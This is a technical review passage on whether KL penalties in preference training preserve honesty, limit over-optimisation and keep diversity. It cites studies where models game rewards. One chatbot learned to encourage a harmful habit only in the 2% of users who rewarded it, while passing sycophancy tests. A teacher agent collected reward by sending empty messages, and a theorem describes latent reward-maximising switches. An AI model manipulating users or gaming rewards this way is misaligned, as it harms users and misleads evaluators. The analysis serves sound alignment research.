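#### Honesty and truthfulness scores

The appendix of *RSPO* also reports honesty and truthfulness scores for the Mistral models' answers. These scores come from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities separately, rather than from human raters or a test with known answers.

| Training | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (Snorkel) | 0.821 | 0.796 |
| SPPO | 0.836 | 0.812 |
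| RSPO, reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.805 |
| RSPO, reverse KL, λ = 1 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| RSPO, forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| RSPO, forward KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 0.833 | 0.816 |
| RSPO, chi-squared | 0.827 | 0.805 |

Tang and colleagues claim consistently superior ArmoRM results, including on honesty. However, SPPO has the highest honesty score in the table, above all six anchored runs, and doubling the reverse-KL weight lowered honesty further. On truthfulness, two of the six runs beat SPPO, by 0.003 and 0.004. These differences are tiny and have no error bars, so they are poor evidence that the anchor harms honesty, but they don't support the claim that it helps either. The table also omits the starting model, so it cannot show whether any of these methods preserved Mistral's original honesty.

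## What a small KL from the starting model guarantees

The case for expecting a KL penalty to preserve honesty, or any other trait, rests on four premises.

1. The starting model has the trait.
2. The starting model remains the reference in every round.
3. Training ends at a small KL from that model.
4. A small KL on the training prompts means that the trait survives when people use the model.

Any of the first three premises can fail. Supervised fine-tuning may already have removed the trait, a moving reference can drift away from the starting model, and a light penalty may allow a large KL. Some developers no longer try to keep the KL small. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models can move far from the initial model anyway. Even if all three premises hold, the fourth may not. Part of it is a mathematical claim,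 so we can calculate how small the KL would have to be.

### How far one behaviour can move

Take one prompt and divide all the possible answers into those that show some behaviour, such as flattery, and those that don't. Let q be the behaviour's probability under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. The KL between the two models then splits exactly into three terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = d(p, q) + p · KL(with) + (1 − p) · KL(without).

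The first term treats the answer as having only two outcomes, with the behaviour or without it:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL(with) measures how differently the two models spread their probability among the answers that show the behaviour, and KL(without) measures the same for the remaining answers. Neither can be negative, so d(p, q) is at most the total KL.

No tighter bound is possible, because a policy reaches this one if it changes only how often the behaviour occurs and keeps the reference model's relative odds among answers with the behaviour and among those without it. The closed-form optimum does exactly this when the reward is 1 for answers with the behaviour and 0 for the rest. A reward model that gives higher scores to flattery therefore steers training towards producing it with the smallest KL possible for its frequency.

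Making a behaviour certain (p = 1) requires a KL of at least ln(1/q). This is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, for a behaviour that starts at 5%, and about 4.6 nats for one that starts at 1%. The table gives the highest probability a behaviour can reach at a given KL.

| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 3 nats | 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 56% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
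| 1% | 8% | 36% | 58% | 77% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 39% | 53% | 80% |

To guarantee that a 1% behaviour stays at or below 5%, the KL would have to be no more than about 0.04 nats.

Removing a behaviour often requires less KL than adding one. If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability q, the KL needed to remove it can be as little as −ln(1 − q), which is only 0.05 nats when q is 5%. Even if 90% of the starting model's responses are admissions of ignorance, a policy that never produces them need be only 2.3 nats away.

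Some traits are matters of degree, like answer length or a score for politeness. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for rewards that also works for these. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a KL of K nats can shift the average by at most σ√(2K). At 2 nats, that is two standard deviations, a level that only about 2% of the reference model's answers reach. (If very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the shift can be much larger, which matters for errors in reward models.)

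### KL values in real runs

Published KLs for whole answers are far too large for these bounds to restrict anything. The last column below shows the lowest probability a behaviour could have under the reference model and still become certain at that KL.

| Run | KL per answer | Rarest behaviour that could become certain |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, target for short continuations | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
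| Song and colleagues, HyPO, 1.4-billion-parameter model | 27 nats | 1 in 500 billion |
| Song and colleagues, DPO, 2.8-billion-parameter model | 69 nats | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Bai and colleagues, usual upper limit | 100 nats | 1 in 10⁴³ |

These models are all old, but the gap is so large that newer runs would need KLs hundreds of times smaller to change the conclusion. At the KLs measured in these runs, the KL alone guarantees nothing about honesty or any other trait a developer is likely to care about. The bound only limits how much a trait could have changed, and the actual changes may have been smaller, since much of the KL probably came from changes in length, format and phrasing.

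Reporting KL per token can make the movement from the starting model look much smaller. Tang and Munos write that the KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 100%.

A per-token average also does not show where in the answer the policy changed. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its poetry critiques with praise, and the policy opens all of them that way. This contributes 3.0 nats to the KL. After such an opening, the reference model would probably continue to flatter the poet too, so the rest of the answer might add almost nothing. The policy would then flatter every poet with an average KL of only 0.006 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

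The bound applies to the true KL, but training code only estimates the KL from samples, and those estimates are noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, instead of using only the token that the policy picked. The estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher. Verifying a KL of 0.04 nats would need an estimator of this kind.

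### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling makes KL values in nats easier to picture because its KL is known. The reference model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The reference model's weights never change.

To find the KL, replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1. For the reference model, u is uniform. The highest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio between best-of-n and the reference is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

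KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The calculation assumes that no two answers have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound, both for each prompt and for the average over prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the same bound from the data-processing inequality, the general rule that sorting outcomes into groups cannot increase KL. (The bound on d(p, q) is its two-group case.)

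The table also gives the chance that the chosen answer shows a behaviour, if the reward model always ranks answers with that behaviour first.

| n | KL bound | 5% behaviour | 0.1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 19% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 56% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 96% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | about 100% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | about 100% | about 100% |

A KL of 10 nats allows as much selection as picking the best of 60,000 answers, and at 27 nats the equivalent number of answers is over a trillion.

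Reinforcement learning rarely uses KL this efficiently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that it needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only logarithmically with n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step builds on the last, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The paper therefore warns against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Using KL to compare changes in a trait calls for the same caution, because two policies at 10 nats can differ greatly in how much of that KL comes from the change in the trait.

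### Rare prompts and untrained prompts

So far the bound has applied to a single prompt. Amini and colleagues note that researchers usually report KL as an average over a set of prompts, and Aouad and colleagues also define their KL budget as an average. The bound still holds if p and q are the behaviour's average frequencies over the same prompts, but it no longer limits the change on any particular kind of prompt.

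Suppose a harmful behaviour has a 1% probability on every prompt, and fine-tuning makes it certain on 2% of prompts but changes nothing else. The KL is 4.6 nats on those prompts but averages only 0.09 nats across all prompts. The behaviour's overall frequency rises from 1% to about 3%, which a developer could easily overlook.

The penalty also doesn't protect common prompts more than rare ones. A prompt's frequency multiplies both its reward and its penalty in the objective, so it doesn't affect the best policy for that prompt. If flattering a group of users earns enough reward to outweigh the KL penalty on their prompts, the best policy flatters them, however small the group is.

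Training on feedback can produce changes that a population average would hide. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapy chatbot with notes on each user's history and character. Only 2% of the users gave good ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from the notes and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the initial model's. The experiment did not test a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a stronger one would have prevented this.

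The penalty has no direct effect on prompts that never appear in training. A policy could match the reference model exactly on every training prompt and behave quite differently on others. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts, so behaviour on training prompts is connected to behaviour elsewhere, but the KL on training prompts puts no mathematical limit on how much the policy changes on other prompts.

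Such spillover happens in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty suppresses the effect and is among the more promising defences. However, the paper also cites a finding by Soligo and others that the misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty. The penalty also made the model much worse at learning harmless tasks that conflicted with its existing habits.

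Developers could narrow this gap, because computing KL doesn't require preference labels. They could sample answers to prompts chosen to reveal a trait, such as questions that invite flattery, and penalise or at least monitor the KL on those prompts. They would still have to know in advance which prompts to choose.

### Wording and conduct

KL depends on the probabilities that the two models give to answers, not on what the answers mean. If the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", a policy that always does so is at least 4.6 nats away. A policy that always tells a lie the reference model tells 1% of the time may be no further away, even though only the lie matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly notes that some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially and add little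 KL.

The LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* applies this to planning. One participant suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, but a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion" is to cheat on the task. The opening post gives a more optimistic view of current training methods, because small updates make a wildly unexpected strategy less likely, but it also says that developers really want to limit changes in outcomes rather than in action probabilities.

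The participant offers no experiment, and the claim is probably too strong. The whole-answer KL does count a change of plan if the reference model would rarely have chosen that plan, but the amount can be small. If the reference model follows a plan once in a thousand answers, adopting it every time adds at most 6.9 nats, as long as the policy carries it out in the reference model's usual words. In a long answer, ordinary changes of style can easily add more.

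### Cohen and colleagues on learned imitators

The starting model only approximates the people whose writing it learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can therefore stay close to the model and still do things those people never would.

Suppose a human critic never flatters. A good imitation of this critic might still flatter 1% of the time, because no finite number of examples can rule flattery out. Averaged over the critic's answers, the KL between critic and imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that always flatters has a KL of 4.6 nats to the imitator but an infinite KL to the critic. A policy with a small KL to the imitator is therefore not guaranteed to have a small KL to the critic, even when the KL between critic and imitator is also small. Training the imitator makes only the KL between critic and imitator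 small.

This objection is serious if developers trust the starting model because it imitates people they trust, but it doesn't apply if their aim is to preserve the model's own habits, whatever they are.

The paper's main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that predicts the human well. There is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first message dated 2040, and then switches to maximising reward.
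2. The second program is longer only by the code needed to specify the event, the goal, a target level of reward and a search procedure. Each extra bit halves its initial weight.
3. Until the event occurs, both programs predict the data equally well, so no amount of data reduces the second one's weight relative to the first.
4. Once the event occurs, the imitator still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2 to the power of minus the extra length. A policy that adopts this behaviour pays for the switch once.

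If the extra code took 100 bits, the policy could maximise reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of about 69 nats from the starting model. Bai and colleagues allowed more than that for a single answer. More training data raises the KL divergence required only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow.

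The theorem is alarming only under strong assumptions. The imitator must reason in something like this ideal way, which no real system can do exactly. The agent must be capable enough to find a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, and such a policy must be harmful. Cohen and colleagues admit that their imitator is unrealistic, but argue that its failure should worry people who build increasingly good predictors, because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

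They also ran an experiment with the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral also played the student, and the agent earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The policy network's design kept the total KL over each 256-token conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty messages. When the student also replied with nothing, the reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used much of the KL budget, but after those, Mixtral gave further empty messages a high probability, so continuing to send them added little KL. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's better than the agent's 89% of the time at 20 nats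 and 85% at 10.

With a total KL budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones. With 20 nats they were more frequent in the longer conversations, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model.

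The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent that incurs a one-time KL penalty to push an imitator into a simple pattern, which the imitator then continues. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best way to earn reward will generally be simple. The experiment also covers only one artificial task and uses a pretrained model as the reference. An instruction-tuned model might be less likely to continue an empty conversation.

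The proposed solution keeps the KL penalty and changes the reference. A "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the human's behaviour assigns to it. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so a policy within a given KL of the imitator is at least that close to the human. The imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

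Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned whether imitation is the right standard. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance. Another argued that if past rewards are a reliable guide in a new situation, past behaviour should be too. Someone disagreed, replying that a person can recognise a cure for malaria as good without being able to develop one.

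One commenter suggested measuring KL at several scales, so that an answer has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A teacher who says nothing would stand out in a summary. But the commenter was unsure whether strange behaviour would reliably get a low probability at that level, and said someone would need to test it.

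## Whether the penalty limits over-optimisation across rounds

As a policy's KL from the starting model grows, its true quality usually rises, peaks, and then falls as over-optimisation sets in. A KL penalty could help by stopping the policy near the peak, or by raising the peak so that the policy is better at the same KL. There is good evidence that it can stop the policy, but little that it raises the peak.

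### The curve of true reward against KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use its method and formula. Human labels cost too much to trace such curves precisely, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on those labels. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was then trained against a proxy, while the gold model's score measured the true quality of the policy's answers.

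If d is the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning
- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling.

The constant a sets how fast quality improves, and b sets how fast the improvement fades. The paper links a to ordinary noise in the proxy, which wastes some of the optimisation but doesn't reverse it. It links b to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores no longer reflect quality. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked at a higher level.

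The formulas also show how much it costs to miss the peak.

| KL relative to the peak | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

With reinforcement learning, the gain changes little at half or twice the KL where it peaks. At about 7.4 times that KL, the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the initial one.

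A gold model can't reveal raters' own mistakes. If raters prefer flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers highly, and flattery will count as true quality. Experiments that use a gold model therefore measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels.

### Penalty or early stopping

The runs behind these formulas had no KL penalty. In a separate test, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied the penalty weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold score. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

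According to the paper, this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and the experiments used only one policy size and one reward model size. TR-DPO, with its moving reference, reached a higher peak than plain DPO, so how the penalty is applied during training can matter. But if the result holds for the standard penalty, choosing β amounts to choosing a stopping point, and developers need some measure of true quality to choose it well.

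### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and then fall in quality as the policy moves further from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

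They tested three losses. Let x be β times the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios.

| Method | Loss | Effect of widening the gap beyond 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | Loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Loss stays at zero |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Loss rises again |

For the same β, IPO ended at lower KLs than DPO and SLiC, which behaved much like each other, and over-optimised less. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. That makes sense, because only IPO's loss pulls the policy back when the gap between preferred and rejected responses becomes too wide.

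Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL grew, so over-optimisation can occur within a single pass over the data. For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy at ranking answer pairs predicted the win rate, so these statistics didn't help to locate the peak.

One drawback of a tight KL budget was that the log-ratios followed answer length more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little freedom to move away from the reference model. Adding a length penalty changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the hump.

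### Rare answers with extreme scores

All these experiments measure average behaviour in particular runs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what a small KL divergence can guarantee when the reward model makes errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x, as with a power law.

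Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives answers with errors above t with probability 1/t³. A policy could behave like the reference model almost always, but give such answers with probability 10/t.

| Error threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL in nats | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |
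| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

The proxy gain stays at 15 points while the KL shrinks towards zero. Replacing the 10 with a large enough number would make the gain as large as desired. True quality barely changes, provided it is not heavy-tailed itself, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If rewards were normally distributed, a KL of 0.0003 nats could raise the average reward by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

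The formula for the best policy is also undefined for a heavy-tailed reward, because its scaling factor Z(x), the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and they accept that real reward models seem to violate it. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed and the proxy scores every answer correctly on average. For answers within one standard deviation of average quality, however, the scores are noisy. Choosing answers with ever higher scores then mostly selects lucky mediocre ones. (They give the limit of true quality as zero. It works out at one standard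 deviation above average, but either way it stops rising.)

The paper gives several reasons to doubt how far the bad case applies to language models. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A bounded reward rules them out, although clipping can cause its own errors where rare large payoffs matter, as in stock trading. A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards can only approximate a heavy tail.

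Measurements on open reward models suggest that the KL penalty can limit over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled token sequences with two such models, and the reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for sequences that would get extreme scores from Starling-7B-alpha. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could test only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a stronger search might find one that raises the reward more for the same divergence.

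Light-tailed errors don't explain why true quality rises and then falls, because it should keep rising if the errors are independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think they are not independent, and that answers the proxy overrates tend to be bad. If so, whether the penalty works depends on what kinds of mistake the reward model makes, which KL does not measure.

### Chi-squared regularisation for fixed datasets

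In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL is too weak a penalty when these pairs cover some answers poorly. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best KL-penalised policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), which is a factor of 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. An answer too rare to appear in any labelled pair can therefore become common if the reward model overrates it.

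χPO adds a chi-squared penalty, based on the average of the probability ratio z = π/π_ref over the policy's answers. The largest possible ratio then grows only like 1 + R/β, or about 11 in the same example. The change to DPO takes one line of code, which replaces log z in the loss with z + log z. χPO also clips extreme values. The logarithm stays because the derivation of a DPO-style loss needs it.

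Chi-squared divergence suits the problem because keeping it small limits how much worse the reward model can be on a new policy's answers, which keeping KL small doesn't do. The reward model's average error on the policy's answers equals the average, over the reference model's answers, of the error times the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average squared ratio times the square root of the average squared error, with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. The average squared ratio is the chi-squared divergence plus a constant.

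Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers. The following version has 1,000 labelled pairs.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The data has a 13.5% chance of containing neither rare answer. The learner then can't tell from the labels which of the two is good and may guess wrong, as in the last column. At β = 0.05, DPO gives the rare bad answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%. Raising DPO's β to 0.2 reduces the bad answer to about 1%, but DPO then still gives the poor answer 7.5% of the time. In a more elaborate example in the paper, DPO fails at every β.

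The same inequality also applies to heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with errors above t, KL falls as t grows, but the average probability ratio rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore block that exploit. It would also block any similar exploit if the errors have finite variance.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the labelled answers come from the reference model, that the network can represent the best penalised policy, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a known range. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It also guarantees only that the policy will do about as well as any policy the data cover well. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to corrupted and privacy-protected labels by replacing the logarithmic loss with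 a squared one.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting fresh feedback on the policy's own answers also reduces over-optimisation. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to a single round of training on previously collected data. Later rounds can supply labels for answers missing from the first dataset, though this requires more labelling. RSPO's chi-squared runs do not test the offline case, because they used new comparisons each round.

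### Four rounds with new reward models

If each round's reward model is trained on the latest policy's answers, over-optimisation should start again from zero each round. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds. If the coefficients a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the gain is d(a − b ln d + b ln k). The largest gain is then k times that of a single round, reached at k times the distance. According to the paper, this should stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

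Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the team collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a proxy and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied three choices and ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

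| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds together; an equal sample from each round, with the total size fixed |
| Reward model | Latest only; average score of all so far; lowest score of any so far; one model with averaged weights |
| Initial policy weights | Starting model; latest policy; a blend of the last round's first and final weights |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL for every way of combining the data, as long as the policy restarted from the starting model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

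Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

Training on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, this meant four times as many comparisons as in round one, so the advantage may come largely from the amount of data. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so fresh answers must help even when the amount of data stays the same.

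Combining reward models helped little with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data. This might suit a developer who can't keep old comparisons, although it requires running several reward models during training.

### Restarting the weights and anchoring the penalty

The initial weights made a large difference. Restarting from the starting model in each round gave the best gold scores for a given KL. Policies that continued from the latest weights over-optimised early and never recovered, and their average gold score did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to find better answers. Policies that started from blended weights improved steadily, but blending could not correct the seeds that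 had over-optimised badly.

Restarting discards the previous policy's progress each round, so the new policy has to relearn it from the new reward model and can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Wolf and colleagues expect that blending might catch up over more rounds, and blending did improve considerably with the larger reward models.

The KL penalty can hardly explain the difference between the runs, even though the restarted runs also kept a fixed reference. β was only 0.0001, so at 200 nats, where the first round collapsed, the penalty was 0.02 points of reward. The likelier explanation is that restarting removed the accumulated damage from the weights.

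Restarting also makes the formula for k rounds a poor guide to these results, because the formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. The continued runs come closest to meeting that assumption, but their first round went far past the peak instead of stopping short of it.

A clean test would vary the two choices independently, for example by continuing from the latest weights with a substantial penalty towards the starting model. The closest existing evidence is a plot in RSPO, where adding a reverse-KL penalty reduced SPPO's decline in later rounds. That comparison changes only the penalty, so it is more direct evidence that the penalty helps than Wolf and colleagues' results are.

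In theory, a heavier penalty could also help repeated retraining settle on a reward model that remains accurate after a policy has optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem on models that change the data they later learn from, which guarantees such convergence under certain conditions. They say PPO generally fails to meet one of these, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. A larger β could help by limiting the change in the closed-form solution. If no reward changes by more than δ, no answer's log-probability in the best policy changes by more than 2δ/β. At β = 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can move log-probabilities by at most 0.2. At β = 0.0001 the limit is 200, which is no practical restriction. The theorem's other conditions are also demanding, so this is at most a reason to try a heavier penalty.

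### Errors carried forward by a moving reference

A moving reference carries each round's mistakes into the next. *TPMM-DPO* tests this by using a larger reward model to label answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then flipping a set share of the labels at random. The Llama model went through three rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. The table gives its win rates against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

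| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, it peaked in round two and then declined. On prompts from a different dataset, the decline with 10% flipped was steeper, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The paper also cites the decline with 70% flipped as a sign of accumulating noise, but most of those labels were backwards, so training simply pushed the model towards the opposite preference.

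The late decline seems to conflict with the argument that a moving reference averages out independent errors, but that argument assumes exact optimisation in every round. With a limited number of labels, DPO can fit individual errors rather than average them out, and the next round then samples answers from a policy that has learned them.

TPMM-DPO's remedy is to build each new reference by averaging the weights of the policies so far, beginning with the starting model. A small training step sets how much each policy contributes, while the policies stay frozen. This step rewards combinations that give preferred answers higher probability than rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the contributions across policies. Without the bonus, the average tended to collapse onto one policy, and the third-round win rate at 10% noise was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. A plain average reached 63.7%.

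The merged reference gained 6.9 points with clean labels and 8.7 with 10% of labels flipped, so most of its benefit can't come from resisting label noise. It may come from a steadier reference, or from using the preference data an extra time to choose the contributions. Because the starting model is part of the average, the method resembles a mixed reference, although it blends weights instead of probabilities. The comparison has no run with a fixed reference, so it can't show whether merging beats keeping the starting model as the reference.

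Consistent errors can also build up, even without random noise. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. Each round started from the latest policy and also used it as the reference. The round-three model's answers averaged about 5,600 characters on AlpacaEval 2, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. It won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after correction for length. On two other benchmarks, it scored slightly below a model trained with one round of DPO.

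They then added a penalty on answer length to the loss from the second round on and kept the moving reference. Answers in round three averaged 2,045 characters, and the length-corrected win rate rose to 50.5%. In this case, penalising one known error was enough to control it without keeping the starting model as the reference.

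## Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Variety in a model's outputs matters because writers want more than one story, repeated attempts at a hard problem need to differ, and each new round of preference training needs answers that differ enough to compare. People have believed that a KL penalty protects variety since the penalty was introduced. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, describes the penalty as keeping the entropy of the tuned model's outputs close to the original model's. The mathematics does not support this belief at the small values of β that developers often use.

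### Wording, ideas and prompts

A model's outputs can vary in wording without varying in meaning, and vice versa, so researchers measure several kinds of diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used three measures that later papers have largely kept.

- For wording, they counted the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, with a correction that removes the bias towards short answers.
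- For meaning, they turned each answer into a vector with a network called Sentence-BERT and subtracted the average similarity between vectors from 1.
- For logic, they used a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications count as more diversity.

Each measure has two versions. Per-input diversity compares 16 answers to the same prompt and averages the result over 500 prompts. Across-input diversity compares one answer from each of the 500 prompts. A model that answers every prompt in the same style scores low on across-input diversity, even if the prompts are unrelated.

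In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also had GPT-4o-mini read answers in groups of four and rate each group's disagreement and variety of content from 1 to 5. For mathematics problems, researchers can count the different final answers.

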